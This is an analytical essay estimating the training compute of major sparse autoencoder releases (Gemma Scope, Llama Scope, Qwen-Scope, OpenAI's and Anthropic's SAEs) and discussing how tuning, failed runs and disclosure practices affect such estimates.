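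They based part of this on how often concepts occur. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need an SAE with about a billion live latents. If an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the number of training tokens must also rise in proportion to the number of latents.

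Under that assumption, compute rises with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute, if the same share stayed alive. With OpenAI's exponent of 1.65, it would take about 1,500 times as much. But Gao and colleagues expected their trend to break at some point, because the number of training tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

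If Sonnet's activation vectors have length 10,000 and the 34-million-latent run used the default 819 million tokens, a version with a billion live latents would take about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a single layer, roughly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3. Both inputs are guesses, but the estimate shows that the remark about exceeding the model's own training compute is plausible.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms, and suggested reducing the compute SAEs need with a mixture of experts or finding ways for them to learn rare features from less data. The Switch SAE takes the first approach and reduces the compute for each token. But if the data requirement stays proportional to the number of live latents, an SAE with a billion of them would still need about 85 times as many tokens as the 34-million-latent SAE, and the subject model would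 have to process all of those tokens.

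## Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2: what can be worked out

Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 all cover open models, so outsiders know the length of the activation vectors, d, which OpenAI and Anthropic withheld. The widths, M, are also public. The main gap is the number of training tokens, T. Setting T to one billion in 12dMT gives the compute per billion tokens, which readers can scale to any T they find plausible.

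### Llama Scope

Training all 256 Llama Scope SAEs takes an estimated 1.03 × 10²¹ FLOP per billion tokens by the dense formula. The team published its learning rate and schedule, but apparently not its token count or GPU-hours. On the model card, He and colleagues compare Llama Scope with the first Gemma Scope and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's SAEs. Their table has rows for training data, layers, widths and activation function, but none for tokens or compute.

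Neuronpedia, a site for browsing latents, lists SlimPajama-627B as the dataset on its page for one of the Llama Scope SAEs, *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*. The whole corpus contains 627 billion tokens, and nothing suggests that the team used all of it. Training the suite on that many tokens would take 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's training compute.

The best evidence for the real number of tokens is a Llama Scope replication script in the team's code repository, OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*. The script sets the number according to the width. The FLOP figures here are dense estimates.

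| Width | SAEs released | Tokens in the script | FLOP per SAE | FLOP for all released SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 128 | 0.8 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.6 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.32 × 10²¹ |
| 524,288 | None | 3.2 billion | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | None |

The released Llama Scope SAEs required about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 2% of the estimate for the first Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind trained SAEs at five or six sparsity levels, while the Llama Scope team released one, and it used five times as many tokens as Llama Scope for SAEs with 131,072 latents.

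The script is not a log of the original runs. In an October 2025 copy of the repository, it calls a training program that is no longer there, and OpenMOSS warns that the examples are outdated. But the script trains each released width on a single GPU, which fits the paper's description.

Guessing the token count from similar projects would be risky. The SAEs in *OpenSAE*, another release for Llama-3.1-8B, have 262,144 latents and were trained on 22 billion tokens, almost 14 times as many tokens as the script uses for the wider Llama Scope SAEs. Training each *OpenSAE* SAE would take an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so training five would take about as much compute as training all 256 in Llama Scope.

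Each call to the script trains one SAE, for one layer, position and width, with its own buffer of activations. If the team trained the whole suite this way, Llama-3.1-8B processed 307 billion tokens. Running the full model on them would have taken about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times the compute for training the SAEs. Stopping each pass at the SAE's layer would have halved that.

Llama Scope advises against using its 32 wide SAEs trained on attention outputs, because many of their latents are inactive. At the script's settings, these SAEs account for 22% of the suite's training compute. They count as final runs because the team released them, though a team that had kept them private would have listed them as an abandoned configuration.

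The team didn't release any SAEs at the third width in the script, 524,288. The learning rate for this width is a quarter of that for the other two, so the team may have tested it. Training one SAE of this size would have added about 6% to the suite's total compute. Training a full set of 128 would have taken seven times as much compute as the entire released suite.

### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* lists the layers, widths and sparsity of 14 groups of SAEs but describes the training data only as a sample of in-house pretraining data. Neither its training section nor the model card for the Qwen3.5-2B SAEs gives a token count, a learning rate or GPU-hours. The table's last column is a dense estimate. "A3B" in a model's name means that about 3 billion of its parameters are active on each token.

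| Subject model | Layers | SAE width | SAEs | FLOP per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 32,768 | 56 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 65,536 | 72 | 2.32 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 32,768 | 48 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 65,536 | 64 | 2.06 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 | 128 | 6.44 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 96 | 1.93 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 80 | 1.61 × 10²⁰ |
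| Total | | | 544 | 1.52 × 10²¹ |

If Qwen-Scope's SAEs trained on more than about a billion tokens each, the suite used more compute than Llama Scope did at the script's settings. To match the first Gemma Scope's compute, they would have needed about 44 billion tokens each. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope both use TopK, so sparse kernels could reduce the compute for either suite to about a sixth. The Qwen team also used OpenAI's auxiliary loss, which would add roughly 10%.

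The share of compute used to generate activations depends on how the team organized its runs, but not on the missing token count. If one pass of each subject model supplied activations to all its SAEs, generation added an estimated 7% to the SAE training compute. If each SAE had its own full pass, generation took about 7 times as much compute as training.

The team took the weight of the auxiliary loss from OpenAI's paper and a method for removing extremely large activations from other earlier work. By the end of training, almost all the released SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. Borrowing settings saves some tuning, but outsiders can't work out from this how many runs the team made before it was satisfied with its settings.

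### What 110 petabytes and a trillion parameters measure

For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind published the storage, the number of parameters and a share of compute. When McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2, they reported about 110 petabytes of storage and over 1 trillion parameters, but no share of compute. The technical paper gives neither a share of compute nor a token count.

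Both updated figures are about five times those for the first release, assuming it had the estimated 220 billion parameters. Neither figure measures compute, so compute may not have risen fivefold.

Storage depends on the subject model, the sites and the number of different tokens. Training compute also depends on what the team does with the stored vectors. In 32-bit precision, each number in a vector takes 4 bytes, and training an SAE of width M takes about 12 × M FLOP per number, or 3 × M FLOP per byte. That is 49,000 FLOP per byte for the narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 and 3.1 million for the widest. Adding another sparsity level takes more compute but no more disk space. A team can also train an SAE on the same stored activations many times, which Koriagin and colleagues found does little harm if there are enough activations.

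The parameter count is closer to a measure of compute, because an SAE has about 2dM parameters and the dense estimate is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. But the number of training tokens is still missing. Training a trillion parameters would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP with 4 billion tokens per SAE and 9.6 × 10²² FLOP with 16 billion.

It is also unclear which SAEs the figure of "over 1 trillion" parameters includes. The single-layer SAEs and transcoders for the base models alone have an estimated 4.5 trillion parameters, based on the configurations that McDougall and colleagues list and the public dimensions of the Gemma 3 models. "Over 1 trillion" is still true, but the team may have counted only one sparsity level, as it seems to have done for the first Gemma Scope release.

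### An estimate with borrowed token counts

McDougall and colleagues wrote that they would discuss a training detail only where it differed from the first release. Taken literally, this means that they used the same token counts as Lieberum and colleagues, who trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on its width.

The table applies those counts to the single-layer SAEs and transcoders for the base models. It treats the vectors at every site as having the model's width and includes one random seed per configuration.

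| Subject model | Vector length | Layers | SAEs and transcoders | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 18 | 552 | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 26 | 712 | 1.28 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 34 | 872 | 3.37 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 48 | 1,152 | 6.45 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 1,432 | 1.10 × 10²³ |
| Total | | 188 | 4,720 | 2.27 × 10²³ |

On these assumptions, this part of the release took 3.4 times as much compute as the first Gemma Scope, or 72% of GPT-3's training compute. The count may be slightly high because the paper lists some combinations of layer, width and L0 twice, and the two entries may refer to the same SAE.

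The token counts are the weakest assumption. McDougall and colleagues restate some unchanged settings, including the learning rate and the bandwidth, so omitting the token count is only weak evidence that it stayed the same. The amount of stored data gives the assumption some support. At 32-bit precision, 110 petabytes would hold activations for about 11 billion tokens from every layer of all five base models, at the three SAE sites and the transcoders' input. That is enough for runs of 8 billion tokens, with room left for the chat models. However, the team may have used a different precision or stored different layers for different lengths of time.

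The training schedule gives a firmer minimum. The sparsity penalty reaches full strength after 50,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, so a run that completes this phase uses at least 205 million tokens. If every run had stopped there, the total would be 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 41 times less than the estimate in the table. The true total is probably much closer to the higher figure, since a run that stopped at that point would have had no time to adjust to the full penalty.

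The multi-layer models are harder to estimate. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. In the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, each latent writes to 13.5 layers on average, so the decoder accounts for most of the dense estimate. Sparse kernels skip most of the decoder's computation and would reduce the total about 40-fold, compared with sixfold for an ordinary SAE.

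McDougall and colleagues write in their introduction that they used a version of these kernels for multi-layer models. In an appendix, they describe training such models with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch, and then converting them to JumpReLU. But they also present the kernels there as part of an experiment with BatchTopK and note that they released only JumpReLU models. Both accounts can be true if the released models include the converted ones, but this isn't clear from the paper.

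### Inherited compute

McDougall and colleagues made each chat-model SAE by training a finished base-model SAE further on chat data. The chat-model SAE's marginal compute is the compute for this further training and excludes the compute inherited from the base-model SAE.

The paper doesn't give the length of this step, but the datasets allow a rough estimate. The prompts came from two open datasets, the larger of which, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million conversations. At 500 tokens each, those conversations would provide half a billion tokens. The next table assumes half a billion tokens for this step and 8 billion for a run from scratch, both for an SAE with 262,144 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B.

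| What the estimate includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Continued training on chat data | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| A chat SAE trained from scratch | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| The base SAE and the continued training | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Continuing training from a base SAE to get a chat SAE takes a sixteenth of the compute of training one from scratch. A team that wanted only the chat SAE and had no base SAE would save no compute, because it would have to train one first. Across all the single-layer models, continued training of this length would add about 6% to the estimated 2.27 × 10²³ FLOP and double the number of SAEs in the release.

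The marginal figure also excludes the compute for creating the chat data. The Gemma models generated the responses themselves. Generation takes about as many FLOP per token as a forward pass over existing text, but usually more accelerator time, because a model generates tokens one at a time.

A crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, starts from latents chosen from the SAEs for those layers. The most useful latents were easy to choose because the SAEs had been trained with the Matryoshka method, which requires the first latents to work well without the rest. The crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values during further training, so much of the learning had already happened in the SAE runs. McDougall and colleagues report that starting this way reduced the training time, but they don't say by how much.

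Suppose a crosscoder on four layers of Gemma 3 27B starts from four SAEs with 262,144 latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens. Training those SAEs took an estimated 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A crosscoder with the same number of latents in total takes about 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per billion tokens without sparse kernels, so a run of a billion tokens would be only 5% of the combined compute. The release has eight combinations of width and L0 for this crosscoder. Adding the compute for the four SAEs to each estimate would count the same runs eight times, and all four SAEs are also released separately. The chat version of a crosscoder starts from the base version, so it depends on one more earlier training run.

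The team also gave a few SAEs a short extra phase of training to preserve the subject model's predictions as well as its activations. This requires running the subject model with and without the SAE's reconstruction and passing the error back through the model's later layers. For an SAE with 262,144 latents halfway through Gemma 3 27B, these passes through the subject model take an estimated 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, over six times as much as training the SAE itself. The paper gives neither the number of SAEs trained this way nor the length of the phase.

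### Repeated runs as part of the release

Gemma Scope 2 includes training runs that many teams would not publish. For one combination of width and L0 in each family of models, at the four selected layers, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained with different random seeds. Researchers can use these to check whether a latent appears reliably or only by chance. If a team made the same runs to check its own results and published only one SAE, the compute used for the others would count as development.

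Every transcoder comes in two versions, with and without a skip connection, which passes the input directly to the output through a linear map. The skip connection improved reconstruction, so the team could have released only the versions that have it. The versions without it account for an estimated 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total in the table of base models. They are useful for studying the skip connection's effect, and outsiders can count them because they are public.

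The development share is a poor measure of how wasteful a project was, because a team can lower it by releasing more of its experiments, without changing any of the runs.

### Six releases compared

Only the first Gemma Scope comes with a compute total for the whole release. For five of the six releases, the developers describe tuning or comparisons between designs, but not how much compute these took. The estimates in the table use the dense formula and exclude the compute for generating activations.

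| Release | Total stated | Tokens stated | Can outsiders estimate it? | Tuning mentioned | Tuning compute stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | No | No | No | Sweeps over width, training steps and learning rate | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | No | 40 billion for the largest SAE | Only as a multiple of d | Learning-rate sweeps and tests of other settings | No, though one grid has token counts |
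| Gemma Scope | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | 4 to 16 billion | Yes, about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | Sweeps over bandwidth and sparsity | No |
| Llama Scope | No | Only in a replication script | Roughly, about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Comparisons of changes to TopK | No |
| Gemma Scope 2 | No, only storage and parameters | No | In part, about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP if token counts match the first release | Tests of BatchTopK and of ways to start multi-layer models | No |
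| Qwen-Scope | None in the training section or model card | None in the training section or model card | Only per billion tokens, about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Only settings taken from earlier work | No |

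## Abandoned configurations and failed runs

For the large releases, compute spent on failed or abandoned runs is even harder to trace than compute spent on tuning. The developers sometimes mention a problem they fixed or an idea that didn't help, but none gives the number of runs or the compute involved. A few smaller projects do estimate their total compute, or list the kinds of runs their figure leaves out.

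### Traces in the large releases

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe two ways in which their runs could fail. In one, the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents was very occasionally NaN ("not a number") at large scale. A single NaN can spread through the weight update to the whole SAE and end the run, so the team set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever it was NaN.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that training its GPT-4 SAEs at higher learning rates was unstable and could diverge without gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient used to update the weights. The GPT-2 small runs did not use clipping. On GPT-4, clipping substantially affected the SAEs trained for the best result within a compute budget but not those trained to convergence, possibly because the converged SAEs used lower learning rates.

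The team presumably saw at least one run fail in each of these ways before finding the fix. But the lost compute could be tiny or very large, since a run may diverge early or late in training.

Gao and colleagues also tried several schedules for lowering the learning rate. None consistently reduced the number of tokens needed for convergence, so they kept the rate constant. However, they kept their method for scaling the encoder's initial weights even though it had no effect or made results slightly worse in tests on GPT-2 small.

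Google DeepMind expected crashes when it trained Gemma Scope, and its data servers let an interrupted job catch up. With a system like this, a crash wastes only the work done since the job last saved its progress. If a job saves ten times per run, an average crash wastes about 5% of a run. Google DeepMind hasn't published how many crashes occurred or how often its jobs saved their progress.

The share of a project's compute lost in a failed run depends on how the project divides its compute among runs. By the dense estimate, one SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B took less than 0.1% of the compute used for all the released Gemma Scope SAEs, and one with a million latents on the same model took about 1%. Google DeepMind could have lost 30 runs of the smaller size and added about 2% to the total.

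OpenAI split its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, into 512 parts that trained together, so a fault in one part could interrupt them all. If the run had diverged halfway through and the team had restarted it from the beginning, they would have lost half the compute needed for a full run.

A suite of many small runs is more vulnerable to shared mistakes, because a bug in the data pipeline or an unsuitable setting can affect hundreds of SAEs before anyone notices. Llama Scope, for example, advises against using a whole group of its SAEs, the 32 wide attention ones.

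### Projects that estimate the total

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, tests whether the metrics in SAEBench can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin gives approximate H100-hours for each group of experiments, and the total in the table is their sum.

| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Training 4 SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each | 48 |
| Training 12 SAEs for 300 million tokens each | 36 |
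| Training 35 small SAEs on synthetic data | Under 20 |
| Evaluating snapshots of the first 16 SAEs during training | 500–650 |
| Repeating evaluations with different random seeds | 40 |
| Evaluating the SAEs trained on synthetic data | 60 |
| Total | About 700–850 |

SAE training accounts for at most 15% of the total, and snapshot evaluations for more than 70%. Chanin saved 28 snapshots of each longer run and 11 of each shorter one, 244 in all. Evaluating a snapshot therefore took between 2 and 2.7 hours on average, compared with 3 hours to train one of the shorter SAEs.

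Chanin estimates that the whole project took 2 to 3 times as much compute as the reported experiments, which would be about 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours in total. The additional work included other sparsity schedules, other SAEs and sweeps over evaluation settings. Chanin left these runs out of the paper because they didn't change its qualitative findings.

Evaluation also made up most of the unreported work, so multiplying an SAE's training compute by 2 or 3 would not give a sensible estimate of its development compute. The ratio depends on the starting figure. The same project took about 14 to 25 times as much compute as the roughly 100 hours of reported SAE training.

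*Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), which concerns models of recorded brain activity rather than SAEs, bases its compute estimate on run logs. It reports about 9,500 GPU-hours for the experiments in the paper and about 15,000 for the whole project, or 1.6 times as many. The difference includes roughly 200 training runs for tokenizers, which convert the recordings into a form a model can use, and 60 other runs that didn't make it into the results.

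Even with logs, it can be unclear what a compute total includes. About 4,030 of the GPU-hours come from the full three-week rental of eight H100s, so they probably include time when the GPUs were idle.

### Projects that list what they exclude

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) puts its reported experiments at 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours and says this excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers. The team searched for good learning rates by hand and then used the same ones in every experiment. The excluded runs probably include most of that search, but a reader can't estimate how many GPU-hours it took.

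Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, give a longer list of exclusions. They used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to change a model's activations and measured the effect on its grammar. They report 1.50 GPU-hours for one set of experiments on Llama: 35.5 minutes for the original experiments, 14.1 for a follow-up and 40.4 for repeating everything on another machine.

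The compute figure excludes earlier experiments, the search for suitable groups of latents, stopped searches, failed or interrupted attempts, CPU-only checks, and scheduler overhead. Zhang and colleagues declined to estimate a total for the project because they no longer had the cluster's historical records and their own timers had missed some of the failed attempts.

The paper documents much of what failed. Six searches for further language tasks stopped before reaching the main experiment. In two of them, the team couldn't find a small group of latents that worked. In two others, the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions too much. In a separate test of two latents from a public source, none of the 64 initial sentence pairs met the team's requirements. These records help other researchers avoid repeating these attempts, but don't show how much compute each one took.

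### The conference disclosure rule

The NeurIPS checklist for authors includes a question on whether a paper gives enough information about computing resources for others to reproduce its experiments. The guidelines for that question add that authors should disclose whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

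Four SAE papers from 2026 that include the checklist all answer "Yes" to the main question, followed by a short justification:

- *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026): "We stated it in both the main body and the Appendix."
- *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026): "Compute resources are reported in Appendix D."
- *The Geometric Wall* (2026) names a single A100 for its GPU experiments and adds: "Detailed runtime breakdowns are in the code repository README."
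- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also names a single A100, and gives about 12 hours per model for training on 500 million tokens.

None of these justifications mentions preliminary or failed runs. The answers can still be correct, because the main question asks only what someone would need to reproduce the reported experiments. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports 12 hours on an A100, which is useful for that purpose and would be just as accurate if the team had first trained and discarded ten other models.

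The guideline is also weak because authors can follow it by stating in one sentence that the project needed more compute, without saying how much. A separate checklist question about the ratio of project compute to reported compute would be harder to overlook. Authors could give a range, as Chanin did, if they lacked complete records.

### How language-model projects compare

Developers of language models make similar exclusions from much larger compute totals. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting an existing Nvidia model to eight Indian languages. The GPU-hours in its table add up to about 53,200, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, translation and experimental branches. In one failure the paper describes, a bug slowly changed weights that were meant to be frozen, until the model scored close to chance on a standard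 test. The table lists only 139 GPU-hours for that training stage, so even several failed attempts of similar length would have added little to the total. The exclusions aren't quite consistent, because the entry for long-context training includes time spent on startup and recovery.

Measured ratios can be much higher than Chanin's estimate. The shares that Morrison and colleagues published for Olmo 3 imply 4.6 GPU-hours of development for every GPU-hour of final training. For Moshi, debugging and failed runs alone used more than three times as much compute as the final models. Part of the difference arises because these ratios are relative to final training runs, while Chanin's is relative to all the reported experiments, including evaluations.

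The ratio should be lower for a large SAE suite, for several reasons. Most SAE runs are short, so a team finds out sooner that a setting is bad and loses less when a job fails. Because runs at different layers are independent, one crash doesn't hold up the rest. Settings also tend to carry over from one SAE to another, so Google DeepMind could spread the compute for choosing Gemma Scope's learning rate and bandwidth over more than 2,000 SAEs.

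*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides further evidence that settings carry over from one model to another. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using the same learning rate, batch size, number of steps and k for each. The width was always four times the length of the activation vectors. The resulting SAEs were usable in the paper's experiments on all ten models, though this doesn't show that the recipe was the best one for each.

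Other designs in the same project were less dependable. According to footnotes to the results, one Gated SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B diverged, and the Gated result for Pythia-6.9B was sensitive to how the team calibrated sparsity. At the default width and length, the diverged run would have taken an estimated 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the dense formula, about 1/900 of the compute for an SAE with 131,072 latents in Gemma Scope's 9B suite.

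These reasons for a low ratio apply less to a project built around one enormous SAE. It can't spread the compute for a failed experiment over hundreds of releases, and small runs may not reveal a problem that appears only at full scale, such as OpenAI's invalid losses.

### Abandoning a design by mistake

The amount of abandoned work also depends on how a team judges one design worse than another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence. On several of the others, a different version did best with each seed.

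A team that trains every version once and keeps the one with the highest score may abandon the better design by chance. Using three seeds reduces that risk, but in Chanin's experiment it raised the training time from about 12 H100-hours to 36 and tripled the number of snapshots to evaluate.

Some scores can mislead a team even when it repeats its runs. Two of the SAEBench metrics Chanin tested got worse as training continued, at least at some of their settings. A team that relied on them could conclude that a run was failing and stop it too early.

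The opposite mistake is to keep an SAE that would fail a better test. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of many models, most of the variation in the activations lies along one direction, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Their standard SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they removed this direction before training and added it back afterward, the error on the remaining variance fell by about a third.

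The standard SAE would probably pass if a team checked only total variance, but a team using the stricter test might abandon that configuration. A high share of abandoned work can therefore mean that a team was careful about what it released.

### Whether failed runs should count

The main argument for leaving failed runs out of a published compute figure is that they depend on the team as much as on the method. An experienced team with reliable hardware may succeed on the first attempt where another needs five. Counting runs lost to a data loader bug would be misleading, because it would overstate the compute that the architecture requires. Anyone reproducing the work also starts from the published settings and the corrected code, so they don't have to repeat the failures.

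That argument is strongest when someone wants to train the same SAE on the same model. A team working on a new model may have to repeat some of the failures. OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2 small, for example, trained without gradient clipping. Another team that developed a recipe on a small model and then moved to a large one could have run into the same divergence as OpenAI, even if it had followed its own settings exactly.

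The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show a similar difference between reproducing a result and applying the method elsewhere. Repeating their experiments on Llama took 40.4 minutes because they had already chosen the latents. Someone studying another language task would first have to search for suitable latents, and that search might fail, as several of theirs did. The excluded work is a better guide to the compute that person would need than the published 1.50 GPU-hours.

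Explaining why a run failed can be more useful than reporting the compute it used. Gao and colleagues explained that large runs needed gradient clipping, so other teams could add it from the start. Reporting only the GPU-hours lost to divergence would not have helped those teams avoid it.

It makes sense to count failed runs differently depending on their cause. Compute lost to hardware faults and ordinary bugs belongs in a project's total but shouldn't affect a comparison between architectures. Runs that diverged or produced unusable SAEs should count in such a comparison if the same failures are likely on a new model. To judge this, readers need to know how many runs failed, why, and how far they had got.

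For failures that happen at random, those numbers are enough to estimate what another team should budget. Suppose a fraction p of attempts fail, each after using an average fraction f of a full run's compute, and the team starts again from the beginning each time. On average there are p/(1 − p) failures before the first success, so the expected compute for one finished SAE, measured in full runs, is

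$$1 + f\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If one training run in five fails halfway through, a finished SAE takes 1.125 full runs' worth of compute on average. If half of them fail at that point, it takes 1.5.

The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of failing. That is reasonable for hardware faults when a team can't resume from a checkpoint, but not for a bad learning rate, which the team will change before trying again. Finding a better rate is closer to a one-time use of compute, and a later team has to repeat the search only if the published rate doesn't work on its own model.

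## How tuning costs change comparisons between architectures

An SAE architecture that needs less compute per run can still use more in total if a team needs many more runs to find settings that work. Which architecture uses less compute overall depends on how many SAEs the team wants.

### The break-even point

Suppose a full training run costs c, a team needs s tuning runs to find good settings, and it then trains N final SAEs. The total is (s + N)c. Architecture B takes less compute than architecture A when

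$$\frac{s_B + N}{s_A + N} < \frac{c_A}{c_B}.$$

If B's runs are half as expensive, for example, B comes out ahead as long as it needs fewer than twice as many runs in total. When B is cheaper per run but needs more tuning, the two totals are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{s_B c_B - s_A c_A}{c_A - c_B}.$$

In an invented example, a full run takes 1 unit of compute with architecture A and 0.5 with architecture B, but A needs 2 tuning runs and B needs 20. The last two columns assume each tuning run takes a tenth of the compute of a full run.

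| Final SAEs | A | B | A, short tuning runs | B, short tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 9 |
| 256 | 258 | 138 | 256.2 | 129 |

With full-length tuning runs, B takes 3.5 times as much compute as A for a single SAE, the same amount for 16 SAEs, and little more than half as much for a suite the size of Llama Scope. With tuning runs a tenth as long, the point of equal compute falls from 16 SAEs to 1.6, so B takes less compute than A for two or more SAEs.

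Rerunning the subject model for every run has the opposite effect. Suppose generating the activations takes 10 units per run, roughly the ratio estimated earlier for a 32,000-latent SAE on an 8B model. A run then takes 11 units with A and 10.5 with B, and the break-even point rises from 16 SAEs to 376.

An architecture that needs far less compute per run will use less in total after almost any amount of tuning. The Switch SAE of 2024 needed an estimated 30 times less compute per token than a TopK SAE of equal width when both used sparse kernels. If a team would need 2 tuning runs and a final run for TopK, it could make 88 tuning runs and a final run for Switch and still use less compute. But the formula assumes that A and B give equally good SAEs, and the Switch SAE reconstructs somewhat worse at equal width. When quality differs, a team has to compare the compute needed to reach the same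 quality, which depends on how well it tuned each design.

### OpenAI's baseline grids

Few SAE papers give enough detail to estimate s. The paper by Gao and colleagues is a partial exception, because it lists the settings they tried on GPT-2 small for three alternatives to TopK: the plain ReLU SAE, the Gated SAE and ProLU. The Gated SAE uses separate computations to determine which latents are active and how strongly. ProLU gives latents a threshold, much as JumpReLU does, and training that threshold requires an approximate gradient.

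For ReLU, the team swept four learning rates, five L1 coefficients and two intervals for resampling dead latents (giving them new starting weights). For Gated SAEs, it swept three learning rates and five coefficients. For ProLU, it swept three learning rates, six coefficients and two approximate gradients. The table assumes the team tried every combination.

| Design | All combinations | Sparsity coefficients | Combinations of other settings | Runs if tuned in two stages |
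|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gated | 15 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| ProLU | 36 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Only the learning rates and resampling intervals count as tuning, which reduces ReLU's 40 combinations to 8 and leaves 3 for Gated and 6 for ProLU. The L1 coefficients make up a sparsity sweep that the team needed for its results.

The last column shows how much the search procedure matters. A team could tune the other settings at one sparsity coefficient and reuse them for the rest, which takes 12 runs for ReLU. This works only if the best learning rate hardly depends on the coefficient. A full grid avoids that assumption but takes 40 runs.

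The three grids may have used a lot of compute, even on GPT-2 small. The ReLU runs lasted 8 epochs and the others 6. If each epoch was 6.4 billion tokens and every combination ran in full with 32,768 latents, the grids took an estimated 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the dense formula. That is about four-fifths of the estimate for all 256 SAEs in Llama Scope.

The TopK training details in the same appendix include no comparable grid. The nearest equivalent is the plot described earlier, which covers seven learning rates at each of six widths. Seven is in the same range as 8, 3 and 6, so these numbers aren't evidence that TopK needed less tuning than its rivals, excluding the tuning of sparsity. TopK may still have needed less, because Gao and colleagues were studying how the best learning rate changes with width, and someone who only wanted a good SAE might have tested fewer rates.

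TopK also received tuning work that a hyperparameter grid would not show. The team used TopK SAEs to test the auxiliary loss, several kinds of initialization, the encoder bias and decoder normalization. Some of the results were also useful for the baselines, but nobody ran similar experiments to find out what would most improve a Gated SAE.

### What setting L0 directly saves

Gao and colleagues present direct control of L0 as an advantage of TopK. This control saves training runs for a team that wants one SAE at a particular L0, but usually not for a team that wants a whole curve of reconstruction against sparsity.

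TopK takes fewer runs to trace a curve than a rival whose values of λ miss the useful range. All the ProLU SAEs that OpenAI trained with one of the two approximate gradients had an L0 below 25, even at small values of λ. Half of the ProLU grid, 18 combinations, therefore couldn't be used in the several plots that compare architectures at an L0 of 128.

TopK's saving is modest when designs are compared at one value of L0. The team interpolated between runs on either side of an L0 of 128 instead of searching for the λ that would give exactly that value, so it needed at least two runs where TopK needs one. A sparsity sweep would already include those runs.

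A team that wants only one SAE can use existing ones to help choose λ. Vafaii and colleagues list the L0 of the Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at seven widths. The highest L0 at each width falls steadily from 445 at 16,384 latents to 207 at about a million. If Google DeepMind used the same λ for the highest-L0 SAE at every width, as seems likely, each doubling of the width lowered L0 by 7% to 19%. Someone who knew which λ gave their target L0 at one width could therefore get reasonably close to that target at the next width on the first attempt.

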